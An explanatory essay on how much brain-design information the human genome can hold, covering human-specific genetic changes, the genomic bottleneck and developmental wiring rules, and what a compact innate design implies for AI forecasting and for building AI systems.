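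### Changes that may have affected the brain

Geneticists have looked for the important changes among sequences that stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. Katherine Pollard and colleagues described the best-known example, HAR1, in 2006. It is 118 bases long and active in the developing brain. It has 18 human-specific changes, compared with fewer than one expected from the rate in other species.

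Later searches have found about 3,000 of these "human accelerated regions", most of which probably regulate genes. If each has five human-specific changes, the changes add up to 15,000 bases, or less than 4 kilobytes. Not all of this is design, because a bias in how cells repair DNA during recombination can also make a region change quickly.

James Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that humans have also lost 10,032 short pieces of DNA that other mammals have conserved. In laboratory tests, about 800 of these deletions changed how strongly the surrounding DNA activated a gene. A deletion can matter without adding any sequence, which is another reason the number of new bases is a poor measure of new design.

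Gene duplications mislead in the opposite way, because they add a lot of sequence at once. Daniela Soto and colleagues reported in 2025 that 213 gene families have human-specific copies. They found 362 members of these families that were active in the brain and present in every modern human genome they tested.

A duplicated stretch of 50,000 bases can store 100,000 bits, a quarter of MacKay's budget. But specifying the duplication takes only three positions in the genome: where the original begins, where it ends and where the copy goes. Each position takes about 32 bits, so fewer than 100 bits describe the duplication. Selection can then spread the copy like any other allele. Specifying later changes to the copy takes additional bits.

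All these figures concern what has changed since humans and chimpanzees split. They don't limit the design that both species inherited from earlier primates, which is presumably most of what the genome contributes to either brain.

### Selection on hundreds of sites at once

Ancient DNA lets geneticists observe selection directly by tracking how common each allele was at different times. In 2015, Iain Mathieson and colleagues studied 230 ancient people from Europe and western Asia and found 12 parts of the genome with strong evidence of selection. In 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues raised the number to 347, using 8,433 ancient people from the last 14,000 years and 6,510 living people.

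The larger study looked for alleles that had become steadily more or less common over thousands of years. Migration also changes allele frequencies, sometimes very suddenly, but a consistent trend is harder to explain by migration. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, for example, rose from almost 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years, presumably because it also had some benefit.

The 14,000 years span about 500 generations, enough for a species to complete one or two replacements by Haldane's estimate. Most of the 347 alleles are far from replacing their alternatives, so they don't strictly exceed his limit, but they show that selection can act on hundreds of sites at once.

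Many sites also shifted together. The study combined the alleles that influence body fat today into a single score, and found that the average score fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. Body fat depends on very many sites, most with tiny effects, so selection on it works much as it does in MacKay's additive model.

Even so, the gain in bits may have been small. If each of the 347 alleles had risen in frequency from 50% to 60%, a single genome would have gained about 10 bits. If each had risen from one in 1,000 to 20%, roughly as the coeliac allele did, the genome would have gained about 440 bits, or 0.9 bits per generation. Weaker selection at thousands of other sites would add to this, but some gains don't last. One allele that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from about 2% to 9% and then fell back to 3%.

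### Was there time to evolve language?

In the postscript to his 1995 paper, Worden uses the speed limit to argue that language can't have required much new brain design. He thinks the human brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits, not new kinds, and that language reuses mental abilities earlier primates had. He proposes that language developed over as much as 2 million years through sexual and social selection, as people used it to display their intelligence.

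Worden presents this as an alternative to the account by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues, in which merge appeared in a single event. But his estimate of a one in 2,000 chance of a suitable 24-bit change covers only the people alive at one time, and there have been about 8,000 generations in 200,000 years. If each generation had the same chance, we would expect the change to arise about four times. Most new alleles disappear by chance even when they are useful, so a single-event origin still isn't likely on these figures, but we can no longer dismiss it.

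The two sides are also closer than Worden suggests. Bolhuis and colleagues describe the change itself as relatively minor, and write that it "built upon those prior systems". Their account requires only that one small change had a large effect, which a limit on bits can't rule out. It doesn't require a large amount of new design to have appeared at once.

Other linguists and psychologists think that a more elaborate language faculty evolved gradually. In 1990, five years before Worden's first paper, Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued that there had been plenty of time for this. By their figures, an allele with a 1% advantage goes from 0.1% of the population to 99.9% in just over 4,000 generations, and many alleles can spread in parallel. Two million years is about twenty times that long, or 80,000 generations of 25 years.

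Worden's own numbers don't exclude this either. At a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain, 80,000 generations supply 8,000 bits, or 1 kilobyte, enough for 250 innate rules of 32 bits each. If the brain instead got a tenth of the 35 bits per generation that crossovers allow, the total would be 35 kilobytes. Nobody knows how many bits an innate language faculty would take, so it's hard to say that either amount is too small.

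The genomes of Neanderthals and Denisovans, our closest extinct relatives, provide better evidence for Worden's conclusion. In 2014, Kay Prüfer and colleagues identified about 31,000 single-base changes that present-day people share but both groups lacked. Only 96 of them alter a protein. At 2 bits each, all 31,000 would take up less than 8 kilobytes, and genetic drift rather than selection presumably spread most of them.

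If language is unique to modern humans, its new genetic basis probably lies among these changes, or among duplications, deletions and shifts in the frequency of alleles that Neanderthals also had. If Neanderthals could speak too, language had longer to evolve, and changes from before the two lineages split could have contributed.

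## How development builds a brain from limited instructions

The human genome probably holds tens of megabytes of selected information for the whole body, but a complete list of the connections in one human brain would take hundreds of terabytes, so the genome can't specify every connection individually. What a small genome implies about the brain depends on how development builds a brain without such a list, and on whether anything besides the genome supplies information during development.

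### Too many connections to list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how many bits it would take to list every connection in a human brain. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses in total. Picking one target out of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes about 37 bits, so the whole list takes at least 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome can store only 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, about 600,000 times too few. Even if every base described connections and nothing else, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

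More accurate numbers would still leave the list far too long. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives estimates of the number of synapses ranging from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, and 37 bits per synapse is probably too many, because neurons connect mostly to others nearby. But even if each neuron's 1,000 partners were all among the nearest 10,000, specifying them would take about 4.7 bits per synapse, and the list would be nearly 80,000 times too long.

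The worm *C. elegans* has a nervous system so small that its genome has room to list every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a table of every possible connection between the worm's 302 neurons takes only about 90,000 bits, while its genome can store 200 million. The worm's wiring is also nearly the same in every member of an inbred strain. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, but it has to produce a brain with hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

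Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". It is more puzzling because large brains don't start out blank. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and newly hatched turtles head for the sea. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome must be able to specify quite particular behaviour without listing the neural connections that produce it.

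### Rules instead of a list

Some DNA specifies proteins, and some controls when and where cells make them. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) stress in *The Genomic Code* that this second kind of DNA works by attracting certain molecules more strongly than others. Which genes a cell uses depends on the proteins it already contains and the signals that reach it. A short stretch of DNA can therefore work like a rule: if protein A is present and signal B is strong, make protein C. Every cell carries this stretch of DNA, but only cells that meet both conditions make protein C.

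Rules like this can control how often a cell divides and what type of cell it becomes. They can also depend on the cell's position. When a group of cells releases a signalling protein, the protein's concentration falls with distance from the group. If the rules specify a different cell type for high, medium and low concentrations, the surrounding cells will form bands of different types, even though they all follow the same instructions.

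Gradients can guide wiring too. In the 1960s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed that nerve fibres from the eye use chemical labels to find their places in the brain. Researchers later found that the amount of certain receptor proteins in neurons changes gradually across the retina, and that the amount of the proteins these receptors detect changes gradually across the neurons' target area. Matching the two gradients puts the fibres in roughly the right order without a separate label for each one.

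The genome also affects how synapses change with use. Many synapses get stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. The same molecules do this at billions of synapses, so the genome only has to specify them once.

### The same instructions in many places

The gene *Sonic hedgehog* encodes a signalling protein that embryos use for several purposes. In the spinal cord, the protein's concentration helps determine which types of neuron form at each level. In a developing hand, the protein helps determine the number and identity of the fingers. It also helps guide some nerve fibres across the middle of the spinal cord. Mitchell and Cheney note that embryos reuse proteins in so many combinations that a given protein can't be tied to one tissue.

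An old gene may need only a new switch to gain a new use. The switch that turns on *Sonic hedgehog* in the limbs is about 800 bases long and lies nearly a million bases from the gene. Mice without this switch have severely shortened limbs, but the gene still works elsewhere in their bodies. Those 800 bases can store at most 1,600 bits, yet they activate an existing signalling system in a new part of the body.

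Large parts of the brain seem to reuse instructions in a similar way. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Zador points out that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, with some local differences. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested how far the similarity goes by redirecting fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use their auditory cortex to see. But its map of the visual world was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, so the two regions aren't fully interchangeable.

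Gene duplication is another form of reuse. In the comments under *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky accepted that a copied gene can mutate into a second complicated protein much faster than a count of its bases would suggest. For example, the genes for the red and green pigments in human colour vision come from a single gene that duplicated 30 to 40 million years ago. The two proteins are still about 96% identical, and changes at three positions account for most of the difference in the light they absorb.

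When a gene adds a new pigment to the eye, the rest of the visual system may need no new instructions to use it. In 2007, Gerald Jacobs and colleagues reported that some mice given a human pigment gene learned to distinguish colours that look the same to ordinary mice.

A change in timing can enlarge a whole region. The founder cells of the cortex divide to make more founder cells before they start producing neurons, so each extra round of division doubles their number. The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic argued in 1995 that a slightly longer founding phase could explain much of the cortex's growth in evolution. The human cortex has about ten times the area of a macaque's, which would take only three or four extra rounds. In 2002, Anjen Chenn and Christopher Walsh altered one protein in mice so that more founder cells kept dividing. The cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, grew so large that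 it folded.

An embryo can add billions of neurons without an instruction for each, because the new neurons follow existing rules. A larger cortex isn't necessarily a better one, though, and the human brain differs from a macaque's in more than size.

### Wiring a network from a small "genome"

Simple rules can produce a large grid or a repeated pattern, but that does not show they can produce a network that does something useful at birth. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether they can, using artificial neural networks, whose abilities depend on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units.

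They used a large network that performs a task and represents the brain, and a small network that represents the genome. Every unit in the large network has a binary label, and the small network calculates the weight of the connection between two units from their labels. A thousand units need labels of only 10 digits, and 10<sup>11</sup> would need 37, so the small network can stay small even if the large one grows a great deal.

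Training alternates between the two. The large network first practises its task for a while. The small network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it can, and its imperfect copy becomes the large network's new starting point. For the digit-recognition task, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times and then measured how well the large network performed before any further practice:

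| Task | Compression | Performance before learning | Performance of a fully trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as after training | – |
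| Running with a simulated cheetah's body | 4.9-fold | close to the level after training | – |

In the first row, a small network of 1,973 numbers generates a larger one of 636,010. Guessing would be right 10% of the time in the first three rows. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%. Shuffling preserves the mix of strong and weak weights, so the small network had also captured the pattern of connections.

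The ratios aren't directly comparable with the brain's because they are based on numbers of parameters instead of bits, and they leave out the general layout of the network, which the experimenters supplied. They are also much lower than the brain would need if every synapse had to be in a particular place, though an animal's inborn abilities may not require that. ScienceBlog reports that Alexei Koulakov, who worked on the experiments, puts the compression for the human cortex at about 400,000-fold and says that technology can't yet match it.

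Zador has suggested that the genome's small size might help, because only general rules fit through the bottleneck. The evidence for this is mixed. Networks compressed on the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly as uncompressed ones, although they inherited 92 times fewer parameters. The compressed cheetahs ran normally, while many uncompressed ones tumbled or slid on their backs. The compressed ones also adapted faster when gravity increased by half. But a network compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than a network that started at random. On the photographs themselves, compression gave the network a head start but didn't make it learn any faster afterwards.

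The method also has an advantage over evolution, because what the large network learns in its "lifetime" changes the small one. A parent's learning doesn't rewrite its DNA. The experiments show that compact instructions for useful networks exist, but not that natural selection would find them.

### Growing modules and growing animals

Later work has moved closer to biology. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes how Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass evolved only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. Their networks could control movement, even though the evolved "genome" specified no individual connections.

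*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) studies the reuse of modules in a neural network. The network receives a string of binary digits and has to report, for example, whether the last *n* digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each time it learns the task for one value of *n*, it adds another copy of the same module to handle the next. Earlier work had tried copying the connections between modules too, but this failed, so each new module needed somewhat different connections to the previous one.

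Training these links directly adds 6,400 weights to learn for every added module of 80 neurons. When a small network generated the links instead, the number of parameters to learn stayed nearly constant as the number of modules grew. The generated links were very similar from module to module, with small adjustments, while the directly trained links had nothing in common. In modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links also withstood random damage better than the directly trained ones. A repeated design with slight variations was enough, and it took far fewer parameters to describe than a separate design for each module.

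Real brains also have to work while they grow. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, evolved a compact generator that takes the positions of two neurons and the animal's age and returns the strength of their connection. The simulated animals had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light. Generators evolved only on the youngest or the oldest version of the brain usually failed at other ages. Those evolved on three ages often worked throughout development, including at ages not used in their evolution. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, so it avoids the main weakness of Shuvaev and colleagues' method. But Fehrman and colleagues decided in advance when and where new neurons would appear.

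Other simulations include that part of development. *MorphoNAS* (2025) grew a network of 31 neurons and 87 connections from a genome that specifies three signalling chemicals and the concentrations at which cells divide, become neurons or send out fibres. *Structure as Computation* (2026) started with one simulated stem cell and rules based on gene activity in mouse cortex. The cell produced 5,000 others. Only 85 of them became mature neurons, which formed a network that learned visual tasks quickly.

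An evolved starting point doesn't always help, though. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) tested networks on balancing a pole. Those that combined evolution with learning did no better than untrained ones, although their behaviour looked much more like that of networks shaped by evolution alone.

### A short description of an elaborate brain

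Because development can reuse instructions, a small genome doesn't imply that the brain is blank or simple at birth. A few thousand numbers can produce a network that reads handwriting without practice. But a small genome does suggest a limit on the information in the brain's design, because the instructions and the process that carries them out completely describe that design, however large the result. Repeating a circuit a million times instead of once adds only about 20 bits, which specify the number of copies.

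Making just one of the million copies different takes another 20 bits to specify which copy, plus the bits that describe the change. A brain with many unrelated inborn skills would therefore need a longer genome than an equally large brain built from one repeated circuit.

A rough calculation suggests that the genome could specify how likely each type of brain cell is to connect to every other type. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted the cells of the human brain into about 3,300 types. A table of the connection probabilities between them would have about 11 million entries. At 4 bits per entry, enough for 16 levels of probability, it would take 5.5 megabytes. That is a large share of the design information the genome probably holds, but does not exceed it. The real rules could be much shorter, because most pairs of types never come into contact and related types presumably follow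 similar rules.

A design can still contain more bits than selection chose, because selection can make use of accidents. The gene *ARHGAP11B*, a partial copy of an older gene, exists only in humans and their extinct relatives. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues found that it makes certain founder cells in the cortex multiply, and that this ability depends on a single change from C to G. Because of that change, cells cut 55 bases out of the gene's RNA message and read everything after the cut in different groups of three, so the protein ends in 47 amino acids that the original protein doesn't have.

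If selection spread this change, it determined one base, which is at most 2 bits of information. But the new ending uses about 140 bases that were already there for other reasons, and mutations in many of them could now do harm. This is a small-scale example of the effect behind Scott Aaronson's first objection to Yudkowsky.

Aaronson also doubted that anyone could always compress the result back down to the chosen bits, since the accidental bits now matter too. It might only be possible to give a rule for choosing bits that work with whatever accidents occur, so that the result usually does about the same job. A description of the brain's design may therefore have to be longer than the amount of selected information. The storage capacity of the functional bases is a safer upper limit on what the genome contributes, because it includes the accidents.

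### What the egg and physics add

DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. A fertilised egg also contains proteins, RNA and membranes in a particular arrangement. If these hold a lot of information of their own, the genome isn't the only limit on the information available to build a brain.

Jose (2019), in *A framework for parsing heritable information*, treats the egg's contents as a second store of inherited information alongside the DNA. He compares this arrangement to a self-copying machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed on paper. In one version of the machine, the instruction tape holds 145,315 bits, and the machinery that reads it can hold up to 31,645 more. Nobody can yet easily calculate how much the equivalent machinery in a living cell can hold. One early estimate for the bacterium *E. coli* was about 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, thousands of times what its genome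 can store. But that figure counts every possible rearrangement of the cell's chemical bonds, and most of those details presumably make no difference to the offspring.

Cells can pass on some information without DNA. In 1965, Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported reversing a few rows of the tiny hairs that cover the single-celled *Paramecium*. Its descendants inherited the reversed rows for hundreds of generations, with no change to their genes.

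In animals, this second store seems less likely to hold much brain design. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the previous generation's genome directed the production of the egg's proteins, so those proteins largely repeat information already in DNA. In 2001, a cow gave birth to a gaur, a wild Asian ox, that researchers had cloned by putting a gaur's nucleus into a cow's egg. The differences between a gaur and a cow evidently come mostly from the nucleus, and the same is presumably true of the differences between humans and chimpanzees. The egg machinery that such related species share could still be complex.

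Much of the brain's construction results from physics. Proteins fold, membranes stretch and cells stick together without instructions for each movement. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to baking, where a recipe doesn't have to include the chemistry of dough. Even neurons in a dish organise themselves to some extent. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* finds that the model that best matches networks of rodent neurons is one in which neurons tend to link to others with similar connections. For some cultures of human neurons, no single type of wiring rule clearly fitted best.

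But physics is the same for a mouse and a human, so it can't explain why their brains differ. The genome determines which of the many structures physics allows will form. Physics also adds randomness, which is one reason even identical twins have differently wired brains. A list of one twin's synapses would contain an enormous amount of information that is in neither twin's genome, but almost none of that information is design.

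### Learning as a second channel

The environment is a much better candidate for a large additional source of information. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, compares what is lost when information is gained by selection and by learning. In his simplest model, a population starts with *N* equally common types and selection eventually leaves only the best. The population gains log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits and loses all the other types, so gaining 10 bits means losing 1,023 types. An animal that learns can start with 1,024 possible behaviours or beliefs and discard the bad ones without dying.

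Learning by reward and natural selection follow nearly the same mathematics. In a standard model of learning by reward, a behaviour becomes more common at a rate proportional to both how common it already is and how far its reward exceeds the average. Replacing "reward" with "fitness" gives the equation for a type spreading through a population. Learning is much faster than natural selection because an animal can go through many rounds of learning in one lifetime.

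Krakauer argues that learning evolved partly to get around a limit on how much information genomes can hold. He takes this limit from Manfred Eigen's inverse relationship between genome length and error rate. Recombination can overcome it, so this part of the argument is weaker than it looks for animals like us, and Krakauer thinks multicellular organisms have coding capacity to spare. Learning can also keep up with an environment that changes faster than a useful allele can spread, and this advantage over selection doesn't depend on the limit.

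Learning is also limited, in Krakauer's account, because learned behaviour can't be more complex than the reward signal that shapes it. A single yes-or-no reward every waking second for 20 years would provide at most about 420 million bits, or 53 megabytes, which is already comparable to the likely information in the functional genome. An animal can also learn by predicting what it will see or hear next and checking the result, which gives it far more feedback than rewards alone.

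In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits. He based this on how much people remember, rather than on a guess about what a synapse can store. In experiments with pictures, text and other material, he found that people retain roughly 2 bits per second. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, several times what the genome probably contributes to the whole body. An adult brain can therefore contain much more useful information than its innate design does.

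Animals can also change the environment that later generations inherit. Krakauer suggests that a bird's nest may favour new traits in the birds that use it, and that these traits may lead to better nests, which favour further traits. Each step adds information to the environment, and selection can then draw on that information. He calls this idea speculative. The information for any inborn trait that results still has to fit in the genome.

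The limit on the innate design still applies, because the genome has to provide the starting connections, the learning rules and the sense of what counts as a reward. But these don't have to include what the animal can learn from experience. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is inborn, but the maps depend on where the rats go. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

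Even basic wiring can depend on experience instead of detailed genetic instructions if every normal environment provides that experience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed this in the 1960s by keeping one eye of newborn kittens closed for the first few months. When they opened the eye, it was nearly normal, but very few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens were practically blind in that eye.

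## What a small innate design would show about artificial intelligence

Suppose that the brain's innate design fits in 25 megabytes, as the genome data suggest it might. It is tempting to conclude that people could work out how to build a mind, but that conclusion combines several claims:

- A short specification of general intelligence exists.
- A system built from it would work without huge amounts of data and computation.
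- People could find it by reasoning about intelligence, instead of by trial and error on a large scale.

The size of the genome is evidence only that a short specification exists. No genome produces an intelligent adult without a cell that can read it, a body that grows according to the laws of physics, and a world with things to look at and people to talk to. An AI company has to supply substitutes for all of these, currently mainly computer chips, software and enormous collections of text.

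### Running a short specification, and finding one

A specification can be very short and still be useless in practice. A program that simulated a planet full of evolving animals might be fairly short, and it would presumably produce intelligence eventually, but it would take too much computation to run. To estimate how much, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020; TAI is "transformative AI") put the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. That is a billion billion times what it took to train AlphaStar, a leading game-playing AI of 2019.

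A single brain needs far fewer than 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Cotra assumes that it performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its peak, for a total of 10<sup>24</sup>. This is a good reason to think that general intelligence doesn't require 10<sup>41</sup> operations once somebody has the right design. But the estimate comes from studies of neurons and synapses, so it would be the same if the genome were ten times longer.

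How much data a brain needs depends on what counts as data. One reader of Cotra's 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* estimated in the comments that the senses deliver a million bits per second, or 10<sup>15</sup> bits in a billion seconds. Another asked how people could then be more efficient learners than AI, since the language model GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or only 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits at 20 bits per token. The first reader replied that most of what we see is repetitive, and that a person takes in only about 10<sup>10</sup> bits of language. By these figures, people get over 100 times as much raw data as GPT-3 did, but only about 1/600 as much language.

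A short specification can still be very hard to find. A 32-byte encryption key is much shorter than any genome, but nobody can find one by guessing. The number of possible 25-megabyte specifications has about 60 million digits. Designing a mind is presumably easier than guessing a key in one respect, because a partly correct design may already do something useful. Natural selection relied on this, but it also had billions of years and enormous numbers of animals to test. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* accepts the genome as an upper limit on the complexity of human learning algorithms, but adds that the existence of simple algorithms "says almost nothing about the difficulty of finding such algorithms".

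In the comments under *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Robin Hanson warned that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a very different question from whether people will find them in reasonable time.

Twenty-five megabytes can hold a great many details. As computer code with 40 characters per line, it would be about 625,000 lines. An insight that fits on one page takes up around 3,000 characters, so the innate design could contain more than 8,000 of them. The design might all follow from a few deep principles, but we can't infer that from its size.

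### Small programs and large weights

AI systems provide better evidence about short specifications than the genome does. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has published nanochat, a program that covers every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), that it is about 8,000 lines long. At 40 characters per line, that is about a third of a megabyte.

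What such a program produces is much larger. A language model consists mainly of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Patel's example is a version of Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Open models have grown since then. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion weights. The sizes below assume 2 bytes per weight for Llama 3, 1 byte per weight for Kimi K2 and 4 bytes per token of text:

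| | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| Code of nanochat | 0.3 megabytes |
| Selected information in the human genome | 25 megabytes |
| Storage capacity of the functional bases | 63 to 83 megabytes |
| Storage capacity of the whole genome | 750 megabytes |
| Weights of Llama 3 (70 billion) | 140 gigabytes |
| Weights of Kimi K2 | 1 terabyte |
| Training text of Llama 3 | 60 terabytes |

Nanochat's code is short partly because it relies on other software, just as DNA relies on the cell. It uses the language Python and the library PyTorch, which take up hundreds of megabytes. But most of that is for convenience. Karpathy has also written a program in about 1,000 lines of plain C that trains GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, without either.

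A short program determines how training turns text into a model's weights, but nobody could recover Llama 3's weights from the code alone. They would also need the training text, which takes up about 400 times as much space as the weights. Similarly, the genome describes how the brain learns but doesn't contain most of the knowledge an adult has acquired.

AI developers have shown that a short program can produce a system with a very wide range of abilities. Anyone can check this by looking at the programs, without settling how fast natural selection works. However, a chatbot built with nanochat is not generally intelligent, and the code behind the strongest models is private and surely much longer.

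The results of these programs depend heavily on how much data and computation they get, so they don't support the idea that insight can replace scale. Karpathy trained one nanochat model for about $100 and another for about $1,000. The $1,000 model has 1.9 billion weights instead of 560 million, and solved about 20% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 8% for the smaller one. Their specifications are almost identical, differing mainly in the setting for the number of layers.

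Karpathy also tested what better methods can do without more data. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then applied 33 years of improvements in algorithms, which halved the error rate. To reduce it much further, he had to make the training set about ten times larger and train for much longer.

On harder tasks, better methods have helped a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of Cotra's forecast, uses estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI for the years since 2020. The computation available for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold each year, while better algorithms made each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. In later estimates, algorithms contribute the larger share. So insight, in the broad sense of better methods, reduces the computation needed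 for a given result. But developers find many of these methods through large experiments, and then use them to train even more capable models. This evidence does not depend on the size of the genome.

### The genome as a forecasting tool

Cotra's report is the best-known attempt to use the genome to predict when AI will arrive. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford that much. Cotra based the first estimate on six biological comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a probability.

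The "genome anchor" assumes that a transformative model needs about as much computation per second as a brain, but only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the genome has bytes, which is 750 million. For the anchors based on ordinary neural networks, Cotra's central estimate was 300 trillion parameters, about 400,000 times as many. The difference matters because models with more parameters usually need more training data.

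Cotra reasoned that evolution searched through small genomes that build large brains, which is easier than searching through all possible large brains, and that AI researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra also assumed the model would have to acquire an ability that evolution had selected for, such as learning new skills efficiently. Selection acts on such an ability once per generation, so each training example would cover between 1 and 32 years of the model's experience.

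Cotra used the whole genome and noted that a more careful version would consider what share of it matters for the brain. In her model, the amount of training data grows with roughly the 0.8th power of the number of parameters, so replacing 750 million parameters with 25 million reduces the data about 15-fold. This correction is small compared with her uncertainty about the number of parameters, which was already a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

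A more serious problem was that nobody knew how to build such a model. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Cotra argued that if this were easy, researchers would already be doing it to save money. She also saw little evidence that standard training methods could find good solutions among such compact models. Shuvaev and colleagues later took a step in this direction by building compressed networks, but the compression was far lower, and they also had to train the full-sized network.

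Cotra also suggested testing the genome anchor with video games. She assumed that a model would have to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new games as well as a person does. If the anchor were right, researchers in 2020 could have trained a model of that size to do this for about $2 million. No such model existed despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor. (AI systems have since become much better at unfamiliar games, but they are presumably far larger than 750 million parameters.) She gave the anchor a probability of about 10%, mainly because it might indicate how many very long training examples an ordinary network needs.

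Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, thought the genome anchor compared the wrong things. An AI model's weights are like an adult's synapses, because both hold what the system has learned, while the genome is more like the training code and its settings. On this view, researchers would need to repeat something like a human lifetime of learning, perhaps 10 to 100 times, while adjusting the settings. Another reader estimated that this change alone would move Cotra's median date for transformative AI to about 2035. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* also rejects the genome anchor but keeps the genome as a limit on the complexity of the learning algorithm.

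I think Byrnes's comparison is clearly better. A language model's weights contain more knowledge about the world than the genome has room for.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the 2020 report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved the 50% date from 2052 to 2040, partly because AI could transform the world by first automating AI research, and might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. This removed much of the motivation for the genome anchor, which was supposed to show how to train that efficiency.

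In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten concluded that the report's largest mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient per year, when their efficiency actually about tripled. The anchors mattered surprisingly little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days, barely changes the forecast. Cotra has since turned to evidence from AI systems themselves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she measured progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete, and reported in March that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

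### Knowledge, learning rules or rewards

AI researchers have argued about what a small innate design would contain, because they want to know which part of human learning their systems still lack.

Karpathy is struck by how much animals can do without learning. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, and he told Patel that evolution must somehow encode the weights of the zebra's brain in DNA, though he had no idea how. He calls pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the internet, "crappy evolution". Like evolution, pretraining gives a system a useful starting point for further learning.

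Patel objected that DNA can't hold the strength of every synapse. (He put the genome at 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base took a byte instead of 2 bits.) In his view, evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, saying that there must be "some miraculous compression" and that DNA encodes learning algorithms that take over after birth.

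The size comparison mostly supports Patel's view. The weights of the Llama 3 model take up about 5,600 times as much space as the 25 megabytes of selected information in the genome, so evolution can't have given us anything like a language model's store of facts. But Patel's distinction is too sharp. The zebra inherits the ability to run rather than an algorithm for learning to run, and deer mice inherit the shape of their burrows. Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small genome can encode quite a few such skills.

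According to Karpathy, pretraining stores facts and also builds circuits for recognising patterns and solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep only these circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core". He has guessed that a good one might need about a billion parameters. Even at 1 byte each, that is 40 times the selected information in the genome. As he describes it, researchers would produce this core by first training on huge amounts of data and then working out what to remove.

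Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and learns nearly everything from scratch. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and provides the rewards that guide learning. Byrnes expects the innate design to consist of learning algorithms, the general layout of networks, settings that vary with age and location in the brain, a reward function, and instructions for reflexes and for functions like heart rate. AI programmers already write much the same kind of code.

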